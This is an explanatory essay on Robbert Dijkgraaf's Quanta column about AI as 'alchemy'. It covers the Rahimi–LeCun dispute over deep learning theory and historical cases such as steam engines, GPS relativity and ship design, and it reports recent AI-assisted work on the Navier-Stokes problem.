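# Robbert Dijkgraaf's essay "The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge" on AI and scientific understanding

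## What dispute was the essay answering?

*The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* is a short column on artificial intelligence by the Dutch physicist Robbert Dijkgraaf. The American science magazine Quanta published it on 20 October 2021. Dijkgraaf asks whether AI is the new alchemy, since its methods work but nobody can fully explain why. He answers that other sciences have gone through such a phase and emerged with deep theories. He took the comparison with alchemy from a dispute that broke out among machine learning researchers in December 2017, and he names the two main parties, Ali Rahimi and Yann LeCun.

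Dijkgraaf is a string theorist, working at the mathematical end of physics. He directed the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, a centre for theoretical research, from 2012 to 2022, and was then Dutch minister of education, culture and science until 2024, according to KNAW's *Robbert Dijkgraaf named President-Elect of International Science Council* (2025), a notice from the Dutch academy of sciences. The Simons Foundation (2025), which funds the magazine, Quanta, lists him as a board member from 2021 to 2022.

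### Deep learning and the black box

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the output to the next units. The weights are set by training on data, not by hand. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers. According to *Establishing a Theoretical Understanding of Machine Learning*, an article about research at Dijkgraaf's institute, deep learning came to dominate the field in 2012, when a team in Toronto showed that these networks far outperformed older methods at recognising images.

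Suppose the task is to spot pedestrians in photographs. The researcher feeds in photographs with known answers and computes the loss, a single number for how wrong the outputs are. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, which is to say how much the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves each weight a little way downhill:

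new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The computer repeats this many times. The rest of the method consists of many refinements that people have found by trial and error.

The result is a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs anyone can observe but whose inner workings nobody understands. A programmer can follow traditional code line by line. An engineer can print out all of a network's weights, but the list does not explain why the network classified one photograph as a pedestrian and another as a lamp post. Chicago Booth's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box* gives a scientific example in AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, because researchers have no easy way to examine what it learned about protein evolution.

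Researchers don't fully understand what a trained network computes or why the training procedure works as well as it does. People tend to conflate these two gaps when they talk about black boxes. The 2017 quarrel was mostly about why training works.

### The award talk

In 2017, Ali Rahimi, then at Google, and Benjamin Recht, of the University of California, Berkeley, won the Test of Time award at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference. The award was for their older paper on random features, a shortcut for kernel machines, which have much firmer mathematical guarantees than neural networks. In the acceptance speech, which he had prepared with Recht, Rahimi told the audience that machine learning had become alchemy.

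Rahimi granted that alchemy worked. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reports that his speech credited alchemists with metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines, just as it credited machine learning researchers with programs that beat human Go players and recognise voices. But alchemists also believed that they could turn base metals into gold, and the Scientific Revolution had to dismantle two thousand years of their theories. Rahimi worried about relying on alchemy when machine learning systems were coming to govern health care and mediate civic debate. For these purposes he wanted systems "built on top of verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge, and not on alchemy".

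The speech supported this with technical examples. In the main one, gradient descent failed on a two-layer linear network, which is nearly the simplest possible deep network. Its units only multiply and add, so a single table of multipliers can compute anything the network can, and ordinary linear algebra can fit that table directly. Gradient descent still stalled before it reached a minimum. The problem had a condition number of 10^20.

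Take an easier case, a loss shaped like a bowl. Let e be the distance of the weights from their best values along some direction, and let c be the curvature of the bowl in that direction, so that the loss there is ½ce². The slope is then ce, and one step of gradient descent turns e into

e − step size × c × e = (1 − step size × c) × e

Each step therefore multiplies the error by 1 − step size × c. All directions share one step size. If it exceeds 2/c in the steepest direction, the factor there drops below −1 and the error grows with every step, so the steepest direction limits the step size for all the others. With a step size of 1/c for the steepest direction, the error there vanishes in a single step. In a direction a thousand times flatter, the factor is 0.999, so about 90 per cent of the error remains after a hundred steps and about 37 per cent after a thousand.

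For a bowl, the condition number is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. With the step size just described, the number of steps needed to halve the error in the flattest direction is about 0.7 times the condition number. That is some 70,000 steps for a condition number of 10^5, and 7 × 10^19 steps for 10^20, which would take roughly two million years at a million steps a second. On a plot, the loss falls fast while the error in the steep directions shrinks, then levels off, and an observer could easily mistake the plateau for the end of training.

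The bowl only approximates Rahimi's network. With two layers, the output depends on products of weights, so the curvatures change during training. Also, an error in a flat direction adds little to the loss unless the weights are far off or there are many such directions. So the example proves that gradient descent can stall on an easy problem, but it doesn't establish how often this does harm in practice.

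A colleague objected that 10^20 was an extreme figure, and it is. Ordinary computer arithmetic carries about sixteen significant digits, so a program would round 1 − 10^−20 to exactly 1. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, a follow-up on his site written on behalf of both speakers, Recht (2017) reported that they had tried again with 10^5 and seen similar behaviour. He also corrected another slide. The speech had cited three cases in which tiny changes upset training, and one of them turned out to be a software bug. A change in rounding had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1, and the program then divided by zero. Recht stood by the other two cases, in which adding numbers in a different order sent gradient descent to a very different solution.

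Recht also had an explanation for why gradient descent does so well despite all this. Practitioners adjust a network's design until gradient descent can train it, and they drop the designs it cannot train. The surviving networks suit gradient descent, and a faster procedure may give worse results on new data. If this is right, gradient descent succeeds more because of how networks are selected than because of the procedure itself. Experiments could test this hypothesis, and Recht and Rahimi thought the field ran too few experiments of that kind.

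Their other main example was batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network during training, using the average and spread of the current batch of examples. It speeds up training, and engineers used it everywhere. Rahimi complained that nobody understood why it helped, though researchers later tested the usual explanation. Because he was nervous, he skipped a line in his text about the technique working "amazingly well in practice". Recht restored it in the addendum, conceding that the passage might sound dismissive without it.

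### LeCun's reply

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook and one of the inventors of these networks, responded on Facebook the next day. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he wrote that the alchemy label was insulting and, above all, wrong. He agreed that understanding is good, but said that another goal is to invent new methods and "yes, new tricks". He argued that in the history of technology the artefact has almost always come before the theory, citing the lens and the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory and the computer before computer science. He thought this happens because theorists, left to themselves, study simple phenomena and turn to a complicated one only once it has practical importance.

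LeCun then called Rahimi's attitude dangerous. Neural networks have non-convex loss functions, which can have many low points, so no theorem guaranteed that training would reach a good one. By his account, the field therefore dropped neural networks for more than ten years, although they worked, and turned to methods it could prove things about. He counted "random feature methods" among the poor substitutes, a dig at the award-winning paper. He compared sticking with such methods to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

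LeCun lived through the lean years he describes and had a stake in the outcome. A taste for proofs may not have been the only reason neural networks languished. In *Establishing a Theoretical Understanding of Machine Learning*, Sanjeev Arora, a Princeton computer scientist who led the institute's work on the theory of machine learning, credits the later boom to data, hardware and commercial reward. If those were what had been missing, neural networks might have struggled until then whatever theorists thought of them. LeCun also passed over the point about health care and civic debate. His list of inventions shows that people used things before they understood them, but not how safe they were in doing so.

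Rahimi replied about six hours later, in a softer tone. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he wrote that he had not been asking for theory in LeCun's sense: "Math for math's sake won't help." He saw a teaching problem. A few people, LeCun among them, had run so many experiments that they had a feel for what would work, but newcomers had no way to acquire it because the field talked about entire models rather than small building blocks. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would let skilled people pass on what they knew. He added that alchemical approaches were important because they fix immediate problems. The addendum makes the same argument. Recht explained that by rigour the two of them mainly meant better experiments, of the controlled sort that a physicist runs to explain a puzzling effect, and that they were not asking anyone to invent less.

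So LeCun had partly answered a demand that nobody had made, but he and Rahimi still disagreed. In an exchange that Synced reported, LeCun next told Rahimi that simple theorems are good, but that there may not be any specific to neural networks, for the same reason that nobody has exact solutions for the three-body problem (the motion of three masses under one another's gravity) or the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow. Rahimi was betting that deep learning would break down into small, teachable facts, while LeCun thought it might not. Neither had much evidence in 2017, and the outcome matters a good deal to anyone who hopes, as Dijkgraaf would, that a theory is on its way.

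In *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a theorist on the blog Windows on Theory used LeCun's joke to argue for a middle position. The theorist agreed with LeCun if the aim is to find the keys, but argued that someone who wants to understand the terrain does well to start where the light is good and work outwards. Rahimi's two-layer linear network is a fair example. It is too simple for practical use, and that simplicity makes a stall in its training easy to study.

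### The workshop in Princeton

Dijkgraaf's own institute took up the dispute a little over a year later. On 22 February 2019 it held a one-day workshop, "Deep Learning: Alchemy or Science?", organised by Arora. The agenda, in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Deep Learning* (2019), lists a welcome by Dijkgraaf, followed by Arora's introduction to deep learning and "the 'Alchemy' controversy". Dijkgraaf also moderated the closing panel discussion, according to the institute's *Videos from Deep Learning*.

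Some speakers' views were closer to Rahimi's than to LeCun's. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University complained of experiments that could not prove anyone wrong and of mathematics that "often isn't meant to be followed". Joelle Pineau, of Facebook and McGill University, spoke about results in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) that other researchers had trouble reproducing. Shai Shalev-Shwartz of the Hebrew University proposed studying simplified stand-ins for real networks and data, which was close to what Rahimi had asked for.

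The abstract of LeCun's lecture, "The Epistemology of Deep Learning", repeats the list of inventions that came before their theories, but its tone differs from that of the Facebook post. LeCun now calls trial and error "a perfectly legitimate method of investigation, albeit an inefficient one", and says that a theory, even a merely conceptual one, "would greatly accelerate progress". He describes the task as developing the equivalent of thermodynamics for learning and intelligence, though he warns that general theories have limited practical implications. In 2017 he had used the steam engine to excuse the lack of a theory, but by 2019 he was using it to explain what kind of theory to look for.

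When Dijkgraaf wrote about the subject in Quanta, he was head of an institute that had already put money and staff into finding a theory of deep networks. Arora had been running a three-year programme on the theory of machine learning there since 2017, with a $2 million grant from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt. Avi Wigderson, a mathematician on the permanent faculty, called deep networks "a phenomenon in search of a theory".

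Dijkgraaf's column clearly draws on LeCun, as he acknowledges, but does not mention the workshop. A set of his undated lecture slides puts the question "Is AI the new alchemy?" next to optics, aerodynamics and steam engines, all from LeCun's list. The column includes Rahimi's charge and LeCun's defence, but omits Rahimi's reply, which included a plea for simple experiments.

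## What does the essay argue, and how was it received?

Dijkgraaf's column in Quanta Magazine is about 1,100 words, roughly a third of them history. His argument has five steps, though he doesn't set them out in order.

1. Nobody understands deep learning well. Dijkgraaf asserts this, leaning on Rahimi. He writes that people have little grasp of how the algorithms work inside or of where they stop being reliable, and he gives no example of either.
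2. Sciences that rely on deep learning may turn into black boxes themselves. He names drug discovery, the design of materials and the analysis of particle collisions. He only suggests this step, partly by asking whether scientists are giving up the scientific method.
3. Knowledge can flow from practice to theory as well as from theory to practice. He introduces this idea with two maybes and leaves the support to his examples.
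4. History shows this happening again and again. This is the only step he argues at any length, with steam engines, ships and alchemy.
5. So the present tinkering with AI may lead to a deeper understanding of the world. He hopes for this and does not try to prove it.

Past cases in which practice led to theory are enough to support Dijkgraaf's claim that deep learning may do the same. To show that this is likely, he would have to give a reason to expect deep learning to follow those cases. The closest he comes is a remark that science has always had a natural rhythm, in which periods of loose exploration give way to periods of consolidation. If this were a law, we could expect a theory of deep learning eventually, but he offers no evidence that science has always worked this way.

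Dijkgraaf also does not answer his own question about whether researchers in chemistry or physics are discarding the scientific method. He responds with LeCun's defence of research on AI, which is a different matter. Suppose a chemist uses a neural network to predict which molecules will stick to a protein. A good theory of deep learning might explain why the training succeeded and when to distrust the predictions, but it would not have to explain why those molecules stick. Dijkgraaf's optimism about AI could therefore prove right while the chemist still lacks an explanation of the chemistry.

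Dijkgraaf's only supporting remark is that it would be hard to have a computer program teach chemistry or physics classes. The remark is now dated, since students get explanations of both subjects from chatbots every day. But the difficulty he had in mind was that a correct prediction can come without an explanation, and fluent chatbots don't remove that difficulty.

### Flexner's title turned round

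The column's title reverses that of *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939), a famous defence of pure research by Abraham Flexner, the founding director of Dijkgraaf's institute. Flexner recalled asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, who was the most useful scientist in the world. Eastman named the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi. Flexner replied that Marconi's share in radio was practically negligible. James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the theory of electromagnetic waves in 1865, and Heinrich Hertz had detected them in 1887 and 1888, neither with any thought of applications. Marconi, Flexner said, had added "merely the last technical detail", mainly a type of receiver that was already obsolete.

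Flexner argued that most of the great discoveries that eventually benefited people came from researchers who only wanted to satisfy their curiosity. He ironically called such work "useless." He concluded that administrators should leave these researchers alone, but he refused to base his argument on their work's eventual benefits. He wanted to abolish the word "use" and thought that a poem or a mathematical truth needed no further justification.

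LeCun's list of inventions that preceded their theories also includes radio. Flexner and LeCun can both be right, because they had different theories in mind. Radio came after the theory of electromagnetic waves but before information theory, which sets limits on how much information a signal can carry. Whether an invention supports Flexner or LeCun may depend on which theory one pairs it with.

Dijkgraaf argues that practical work can produce fundamental theory. His title keeps Flexner's irony and calls such theory "uselessness". He doesn't reject Flexner's view, and he borrows from the physicist Niels Bohr the notion of a "great truth", whose opposite is also a great truth. The two arguments are closer than their titles. In a passage Dijkgraaf doesn't mention, Flexner had already written that practical difficulties in industry quite often set off theoretical inquiries. His example was Louis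 Pasteur, who drew far-reaching theoretical conclusions from the troubles of brewers and wine growers.

Dijkgraaf had written a companion to Flexner's essay for a reissue, *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (2017). He opens the companion at the 1939 New York World's Fair, which had a talking robot and an early dishwasher but nothing on nuclear energy or electronic computers. He writes that both had beginnings at the institute. Flexner had hired John von Neumann, who was known for pure mathematics and the foundations of quantum theory. Von Neumann was fascinated by Alan Turing's abstract idea of a universal calculating machine, and when the nuclear bomb programme needed large calculations, he gathered engineers at the institute to build such a machine.

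The companion essay anticipates some of the later column. Dijkgraaf calls the line between useful and useless knowledge artificial, prefers the chemist George Porter's terms "applied" and "not-yet-applied" research, and describes feedback loops between the two. But he was mainly arguing for basic research and its funding. An excerpt in the Institute for Advanced Study's *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* includes his complaint that US federal spending on research and development had fallen from 2.1 per cent of GDP in 1964 to less than 0.8 per cent. In *What is the usefulness of useless knowledge?* (2017), an interview with the German broadcaster DW, he said that society's immense breakthroughs "always" came as spin-offs of fundamental enquiry. Four years later, he gave examples of fundamental theory emerging as a spin-off of applied work.

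The phrase had changed its meaning by the time Dijkgraaf wrote the essay. EMBL's *The usefulness of useless knowledge* (2018), an article about a seminar he gave at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, records a longer version, "the uselessness of the usefulness of useless knowledge". His example was superconductivity, where a fundamental discovery led to a technology that led to another fundamental discovery. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered in 1911 that some very cold materials lose their electrical resistance. Engineers later used superconductors to make powerful magnets, and physicists used such magnets in the Large Hadron Collider, where they found the Higgs boson.

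In that story the magnets are a tool, and nobody learns anything about magnets by finding the Higgs boson. In the 2021 sense, the technology itself needs explaining. Thermodynamics explains steam engines, and the theory Dijkgraaf hopes for would explain neural networks. A biologist who uses a network to study proteins fits the 2018 meaning, and a physicist who studies the network fits the 2021 one. The column's title and history concern the physicist's kind of work, while its worry about black boxes in science concerns the biologist's.

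Dijkgraaf had used the new meaning a few months before the column, in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, the slides for a lecture that its host, FS Club (2021), dates to 15 June. There he glosses the shorter phrase as "from applications to experiments to theory". The slide starts with steam engines, moves to controlled experiments and ends with ΔS ≥ 0, the law that entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, never decreases in an isolated system. The column leaves out the controlled experiments. In it, the laws emerge slowly from a "thick mist of practical considerations", after a long and confusing period of experimentation. That is a pity, because Rahimi and Recht had asked for controlled experiments.

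### Seven miles a day

Dijkgraaf uses general relativity to illustrate the usual path from theory to practical use. Einstein began with the idea that the laws of physics should hold for all observers, however they move, and turned it into a theory of gravity. Without that theory, Dijkgraaf writes, the GPS in a smartphone would drift off course by about 7 miles a day.

The sum behind this is short. A GPS satellite broadcasts the time on its atomic clock, and a receiver works out the distance from how long the signal took to arrive. An error in the clock therefore becomes an error in the distance. The satellite moves at about 4 kilometres a second, and this motion makes its clock lose about 7 microseconds a day against a clock on the ground. Gravity is weaker 20,000 kilometres up, which makes the clock gain about 45 microseconds. The net gain is 38 microseconds a day, and light covers a fair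 distance in that time:

38 × 10⁻⁶ s × 3 × 10⁸ m/s = 11,400 m

That is 11.4 kilometres, or 7 miles. The claim is standard. *Relativity and the Global Positioning System* (Ashby, 2002), written by a physicist who had worked on the system in its early days, also gives navigational errors of more than 11 kilometres after a day without corrections.

But 7 miles is the error in the distance to each satellite, which need not be the error in the receiver's position. Receivers have cheap clocks and don't know the exact time, so they have to work it out along with their three coordinates. That makes four unknowns, and it takes four satellites to find them. Write r for the receiver's position, t for the moment when the signals arrive, and rᵢ and tᵢ for the place and time at which satellite i sent its signal. Ashby's equations are then

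|r − rᵢ| = c (t − tᵢ), for i = 1, 2, 3, 4

where c is the speed of light. Suppose now that all four satellite clocks are fast by the same amount. Every tᵢ goes up by that amount. The receiver can satisfy all four equations with the old position and a value of t that is too large by the same amount, because the error cancels in t − tᵢ. It knows where it is and has the wrong time. GPS World's *Inside the box* reaches this conclusion for satellites in identical circular orbits: the position would be unaffected, while the time would go wrong by 38 microseconds a day, when users expect it to be right to a tenth of a microsecond.

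Only errors that all the satellites share cancel out. Real orbits are slightly elliptical and differ from one another, and GPS World puts the resulting distance error at up to 15 metres in a fairly typical case. Errors of kilometres could also return if the ground stations reset the satellites' clocks at different times of day without correcting their rates. The clocks would then differ by many microseconds, and those differences would not cancel. So GPS does need relativity, though without it the phone's owner would not necessarily end up 7 miles away.

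Ashby's account of the first GPS satellite, launched in 1977, complicates the example. Before the launch, those involved knew that the satellite's clock would need a relativistic correction, but they were unsure how large it should be, or even whether it should be positive or negative. The builders gave the clock an adjustable range wide enough for every possibility. They then let it run in orbit for three weeks and measured the shift, which agreed with the calculation to within 1 per cent. They knew from theory to expect a shift, but they could have set the clock from the measurement alone.

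### Between LeCun and Rahimi

Dijkgraaf agrees with LeCun about the history but keeps the word "alchemy", which LeCun had called insulting. Later in the same dispute, according to VentureBeat, LeCun again rejected the comparison, calling deep learning "bona fide engineering and empirical science" and mocking people who dismiss such work as alchemy. Dijkgraaf accepts the comparison and presents it favorably. He thinks alchemy was a useful and perhaps necessary forerunner of chemistry, and he looks forward to a golden age of "modern-day alchemy, in the best sense of the word".

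Dijkgraaf concedes more to Rahimi here than LeCun does, because a forerunner is something a field has to grow out of. LeCun's label, engineering, implies no defect, since engineering can be a mature discipline even where theory lags behind it. Dijkgraaf's summary of LeCun's position is already closer to the forerunner view, because it has LeCun describing an adolescent phase marked by confusion and overconfidence.

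Towards the end, Dijkgraaf also warns against repeating the mistakes of alchemy and astrology. He calls alchemy a "hyper-science" that "overpromised and underdelivered", and says people took astrological predictions so seriously that they fitted their lives to the theory. He sees the same magical thinking in modern society, which he believes trusts algorithms too much and does not question their logical or ethical basis.

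That comes close to Rahimi's worry about health care and civic debate, but Dijkgraaf does not say which uses of AI should wait for better understanding, or what checks might substitute for it in the meantime. His historical argument doesn't resolve this, because a theory that arrives decades later is too late for a patient whose treatment depends on the system now. He could have argued that careful testing can make a machine safe enough before anyone has a theory of it, but he doesn't.

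Dijkgraaf does not call for research into why AI works, or for money to fund it, as he had done for basic science in 2017. His last sentence begins "We can only hope", and the hope covers quantum devices and genetic editing as well as AI. He also does not discuss the possibility that people might lose control of AI systems. When he writes of "omnipotent algorithms", he is criticizing people who put too much confidence in them.

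### Reception and parallel views

The column drew very little response. Scholars may have cited it, but no substantive reply has turned up, and most of what has is copied text. Eponymous Pickle's *Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* (2022), a blog post, reproduces the opening paragraphs and has no comments. The blog beSpacific also ran an excerpt, with comments closed. The Living Library, a digest about innovation in governance, credits the piece to "Maggie Chiang for Quanta Magazine", but Chiang drew the illustration.

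The closest thing to a rebuttal came from the blog (Roughly) Daily, which reprinted most of the essay and, "for a less optimistic view", recommended an article on neuroscientists who are mapping the brain in great detail but cannot make sense of the map. Dijkgraaf did not write a follow-up in Quanta Magazine, where the essay appeared, and a list of his pieces there had nothing newer in October 2025. His move into the Dutch government in 2022 may be part of the reason.

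Other writers reached similar or opposite views without mentioning Dijkgraaf. Alberto Romero reached much the same conclusion after the release of GPT-4. In *Perhaps AI Is Modern Alchemy. And That’s Not a Bad Thing*, published in his AI newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge, he calls AI an "aspiring science" and treats the comparison with alchemy as almost a compliment, since chemistry grew out of alchemy. Unlike Dijkgraaf, he thinks that alchemy was rather useless in practice and that AI differs from it because AI works. Rahimi had granted that alchemy worked, so he would not have accepted that contrast.

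Romero also addresses an objection that Dijkgraaf never considers. The machine ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert argued that many of the younger people who build AI are not interested in theory and do not care whether their work counts as science. If so, the tinkering may continue without anyone developing a theory from it. Romero answers that alchemists did not care about science in the modern sense either, and that today's builders are not stopping others from looking for a theory. He admits that the size and cost of the leading systems are a barrier to outsiders, and wants governments to pay. This seems the right place to challenge Dijkgraaf's argument, because practice only leads to theory if somebody has the wish and the means to study it.

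The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take a view closer to Rahimi's. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they tell the story of Lucie, whose bank rejects her mortgage application because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. Its programmers trained it on millions of past cases that human assessors had scored. The bank is willing to show Lucie a diagram of the network, with ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections, and she can watch the numbers pass through it until 550 comes out. But nobody at the bank can tell her whether the problem was her income, her late card payments or the accounts she follows on Twitter.

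Lucie needs a reason so that she can do better next time and doesn't feel the decision was arbitrary. The bank needs one to find out when the system makes mistakes. Cappelen and Dever extend the point to prison, medicine and research, and do not want people to live under decisions whose grounds they cannot understand. They point out that the human brain is a black box in much the same sense, and that people can still explain themselves. They propose adapting philosophical theories of how words and thoughts get their meaning, which look beyond the machinery to things like its history and surroundings. The kind of general theory of deep learning that Dijkgraaf hopes for might explain why training on old credit cases works at all without explaining why Lucie got 550.

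## Do the historical examples support the argument?

In his Quanta Magazine column, Dijkgraaf calls thermodynamics "perhaps the best illustration" of theory coming out of practice, and the dates support him. Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger, had a steam engine working in 1712, and James Watt patented a much better one in 1769. The French engineer Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of such engines in 1824. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) gave thermodynamics roughly its present form around 1850, when steam engines had been in use for well over a century.

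### Steam engines

According to an old maxim, science got more out of the steam engine than it put in. Today in Science History attributes the maxim to the chemist Lawrence Joseph Henderson, perhaps in 1917. In his 1963 article *The Origins of the Steam Engine*, the historian Eugene Ferguson argued that it fits the steam engine particularly badly. Before Newcomen built his engine, Galileo, Torricelli and Pascal had established that the atmosphere exerts pressure, and von Guericke, Huygens and Papin had devised ways to make it do work. Ferguson called this earlier science "an indispensable prerequisite" of Newcomen's engine, though he granted that nobody clearly understood the engine's thermodynamics until about 1860.

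The engine did run on air pressure. A boiler filled an upright cylinder with steam, and a jet of cold water then condensed the steam and left a partial vacuum. The atmosphere pushed the piston down, which lifted a pump rod at the other end of a rocking beam. By Ferguson's figures, the first cylinder was 21 inches across and the effective vacuum was about half an atmosphere. The piston's area was 0.22 square metres, so the force on it was

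0.22 m² × 50,000 N/m² = 11,000 N

which is the weight of a little over a tonne. At 14 strokes a minute, this gave about six horsepower. Anyone who knew the science of the 1690s could have estimated that force. Nobody could have worked out how little coal the engine might burn, and that is the question thermodynamics eventually answered.

We can only guess how much of this science Newcomen knew, because he left no account of where his ideas came from. Papin had published a design with a piston and condensing steam in 1690, and Ferguson thinks we should assume that Newcomen knew of it. Papin meant to cool the cylinder from outside, which would have allowed only three or four strokes a minute. According to a Swedish engineer, Marten Triewald, Newcomen discovered the faster method when water leaked into a cylinder by accident and the sudden vacuum wrecked the machine. Another contemporary, John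 Desaguliers, wrote that "almost every Improvement has been owing to Chance". Ferguson considers both witnesses vain and opinionated, and adds that even if the leak story is true, Newcomen still had to work out from the wreckage what had happened.

Chance played a smaller part later. John Smeaton tested engines methodically to find the best proportions and operating conditions. *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021), an online history, reports that an engine Smeaton built in 1775 produced 72 horsepower, against 60 for its predecessors combined, on roughly 60 per cent of their coal. It therefore used about half as much coal per horsepower. Watt's main invention was a separate vessel for condensing the steam, which let the cylinder stay hot. He knew Joseph Black, the Glasgow chemist who had discovered latent heat, the large amount of heat that water absorbs as it turns to steam. Watt later said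 that Black's theory had not suggested the invention, but that Black's way of reasoning and experimenting had helped him.

Jason Crawford (2018), who writes about the history of technology, concludes that engineers need thermodynamics to optimise an engine but not to invent one. Smeaton's results suggest that they can also do a lot of optimising without it.

Carnot's theory grew out of this practical work. Angelo Baracca's *Technological Breakthroughs, Energy, and Efficiency* (2023) traces it back to Smeaton's experiments on waterwheels, by way of a general theory of machines by Carnot's father, Lazare. Carnot asked how much work an engine could possibly get from heat. He imagined an ideal engine that could also run backwards, using work to carry heat from the condenser to the boiler. If another engine got more work from the same heat, it could drive the ideal engine backwards, put all the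 heat back and still have work left over. Carnot took that to be impossible, so no engine could do better than the ideal one, whatever substance it used.

He got there with a mistaken idea of heat. Carnot treated it as a fluid that passes through the engine without being used up, like water over a wheel. Clausius and Kelvin kept his conclusion but recognised that some of the heat turns into work. In their version, the engine takes heat Q(hot) from the boiler, gives Q(cold) to the condenser and turns the difference into work. The boiler loses entropy Q(hot)/T(hot) and the condenser gains Q(cold)/T(cold), with temperatures measured from absolute zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the gain must be at least as large as the loss. It follows that

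efficiency = 1 − Q(cold)/Q(hot) ≤ 1 − T(cold)/T(hot)

For a boiler at 373 K (100 °C) and a condenser at 303 K (30 °C), the limit is 1 − 303/373, or about 19 per cent.

Early engines fell far short of Carnot's limit. Estimates usually put the efficiency of Newcomen's engine under 1 per cent and Watt's at 2 or 3 per cent. Even in the 1860s, according to *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023), a typical ocean steamship burned five pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. Five pounds of decent coal hold about 68 megajoules, and a horsepower-hour is 2.7 megajoules, so the efficiency was about 4 per cent. This figure includes heat lost up the funnel, which Carnot's limit leaves out, but even if half the heat escaped that way, the engine itself would have been only 8 per cent efficient.

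Engineers could now see how much more efficient their engines could become, and that a hotter boiler would raise the limit. Steam at five atmospheres condenses at about 425 K, for which the limit is 29 per cent. Builders had been using high-pressure steam since about 1800, so the theory mostly explained why an existing practice worked. Rudolf Diesel's engine is a better example of the theory helping an engineer build something new. In the 1890s he tried to get as close as he could to Carnot's ideal engine. He had to compromise a good deal, but his 1897 engine reached an efficiency of about 26 per cent.

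The theory also spread far beyond engines, which supports Dijkgraaf's case more than its use to engineers does. The Dutch historian Frans van Lunteren (2011) describes how French engineers, hoping to catch up with Britain, studied machines systematically and introduced the concept of mechanical work. By the middle of the century, German and British scientists had made energy a central idea of physics. Physiologists then used it to argue that the energy a living body takes in and gives out must balance, much as in a steam engine, with no room for a special life force.

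### Ships

Dijkgraaf's second example is weaker. People did build good ships for thousands of years without a theory of fluids, but his statement that the Navier-Stokes equations appeared "only in the 19th century" leaves out a lot of earlier theory. Leonhard Euler published equations for fluids without internal friction in 1757. *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (2026) counts them among the earliest partial differential equations in mathematical physics.

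This theory was no use for designing hulls. Jean d'Alembert had shown in 1752 that a body moving steadily through a frictionless fluid should meet no resistance, which sailors knew to be false. Claude-Louis Navier added internal friction in 1822, and George Gabriel Stokes derived the resulting equations more convincingly in 1845. Navier was an engineer of roads and bridges, and Stokes applied the equations to pendulums slowed by the air. Neither started from shipbuilding, so the connection between ships and the equations is much less direct than the one between steam engines and Carnot.

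Shipbuilders also couldn't solve the equations for a real hull. William Froude got round this by towing scale models along a tank he opened near Torquay in 1872. A hull meets resistance from the waves it makes and from friction with the water. Froude realised that a model makes the same pattern of waves as the ship if speed divided by the square root of length is the same for both. A 4-metre model of a 100-metre ship is 25 times shorter, so if the ship moves at 10 metres a second, the model should move at 10/√25, or 2 metres a second. At matching speeds, wave resistance grows with the cube of the length, so the ship's is 25³ = 15,625 times the model's.

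Friction follows a different rule. For the model to reproduce it in the same way, its speed times its length would have to match the ship's, so it would have to move at 250 metres a second. Froude therefore measured friction separately by towing planks. He subtracted the model's calculated friction from its total resistance, scaled up the remainder and added the friction calculated for the full-size ship. This was much closer to the controlled experiments that Rahimi and Recht wanted for neural networks than to pure tinkering or solving the Navier-Stokes equations.

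The column also describes the million-dollar prize problem about the equations as unsolved, which is now out of date. The question is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", with the speed becoming infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, gives a proof that blow-up can happen. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof and that the proof checker Lean has confirmed it.

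The proof uses an outside force that stirs the fluid. Joseph Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls this a controversial loophole, though one that seems to qualify for the prize. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a proof without the force, made with heavy use of AI. Hamza Faisal's *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026) reports that the Lean version of this proof assumes a numerical result that they had not released by the next day. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says the problem has "apparently been settled" and describes the process for awarding the prize money as "deliberately unhurried".

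AI has settled a question that Dijkgraaf placed at the frontier of mathematics, in a way that supports his worry about black boxes. Mathematicians told Geoff Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, that they weren't learning much from OpenAI's solution. That may change as they study it. They can inspect a proof line by line, which makes it more promising to study than a list of network weights.

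### Alchemy

Dijkgraaf's essay treats alchemy as a forerunner of chemistry. He was more cautious in his lecture slides a few months earlier, where he wrote "Proto-chemistry?" A column in the Washington Examiner still takes the older view, calling Isaac Newton's thousands of hours of alchemy a tragedy, and predicts that AI will be the alchemy of this century.

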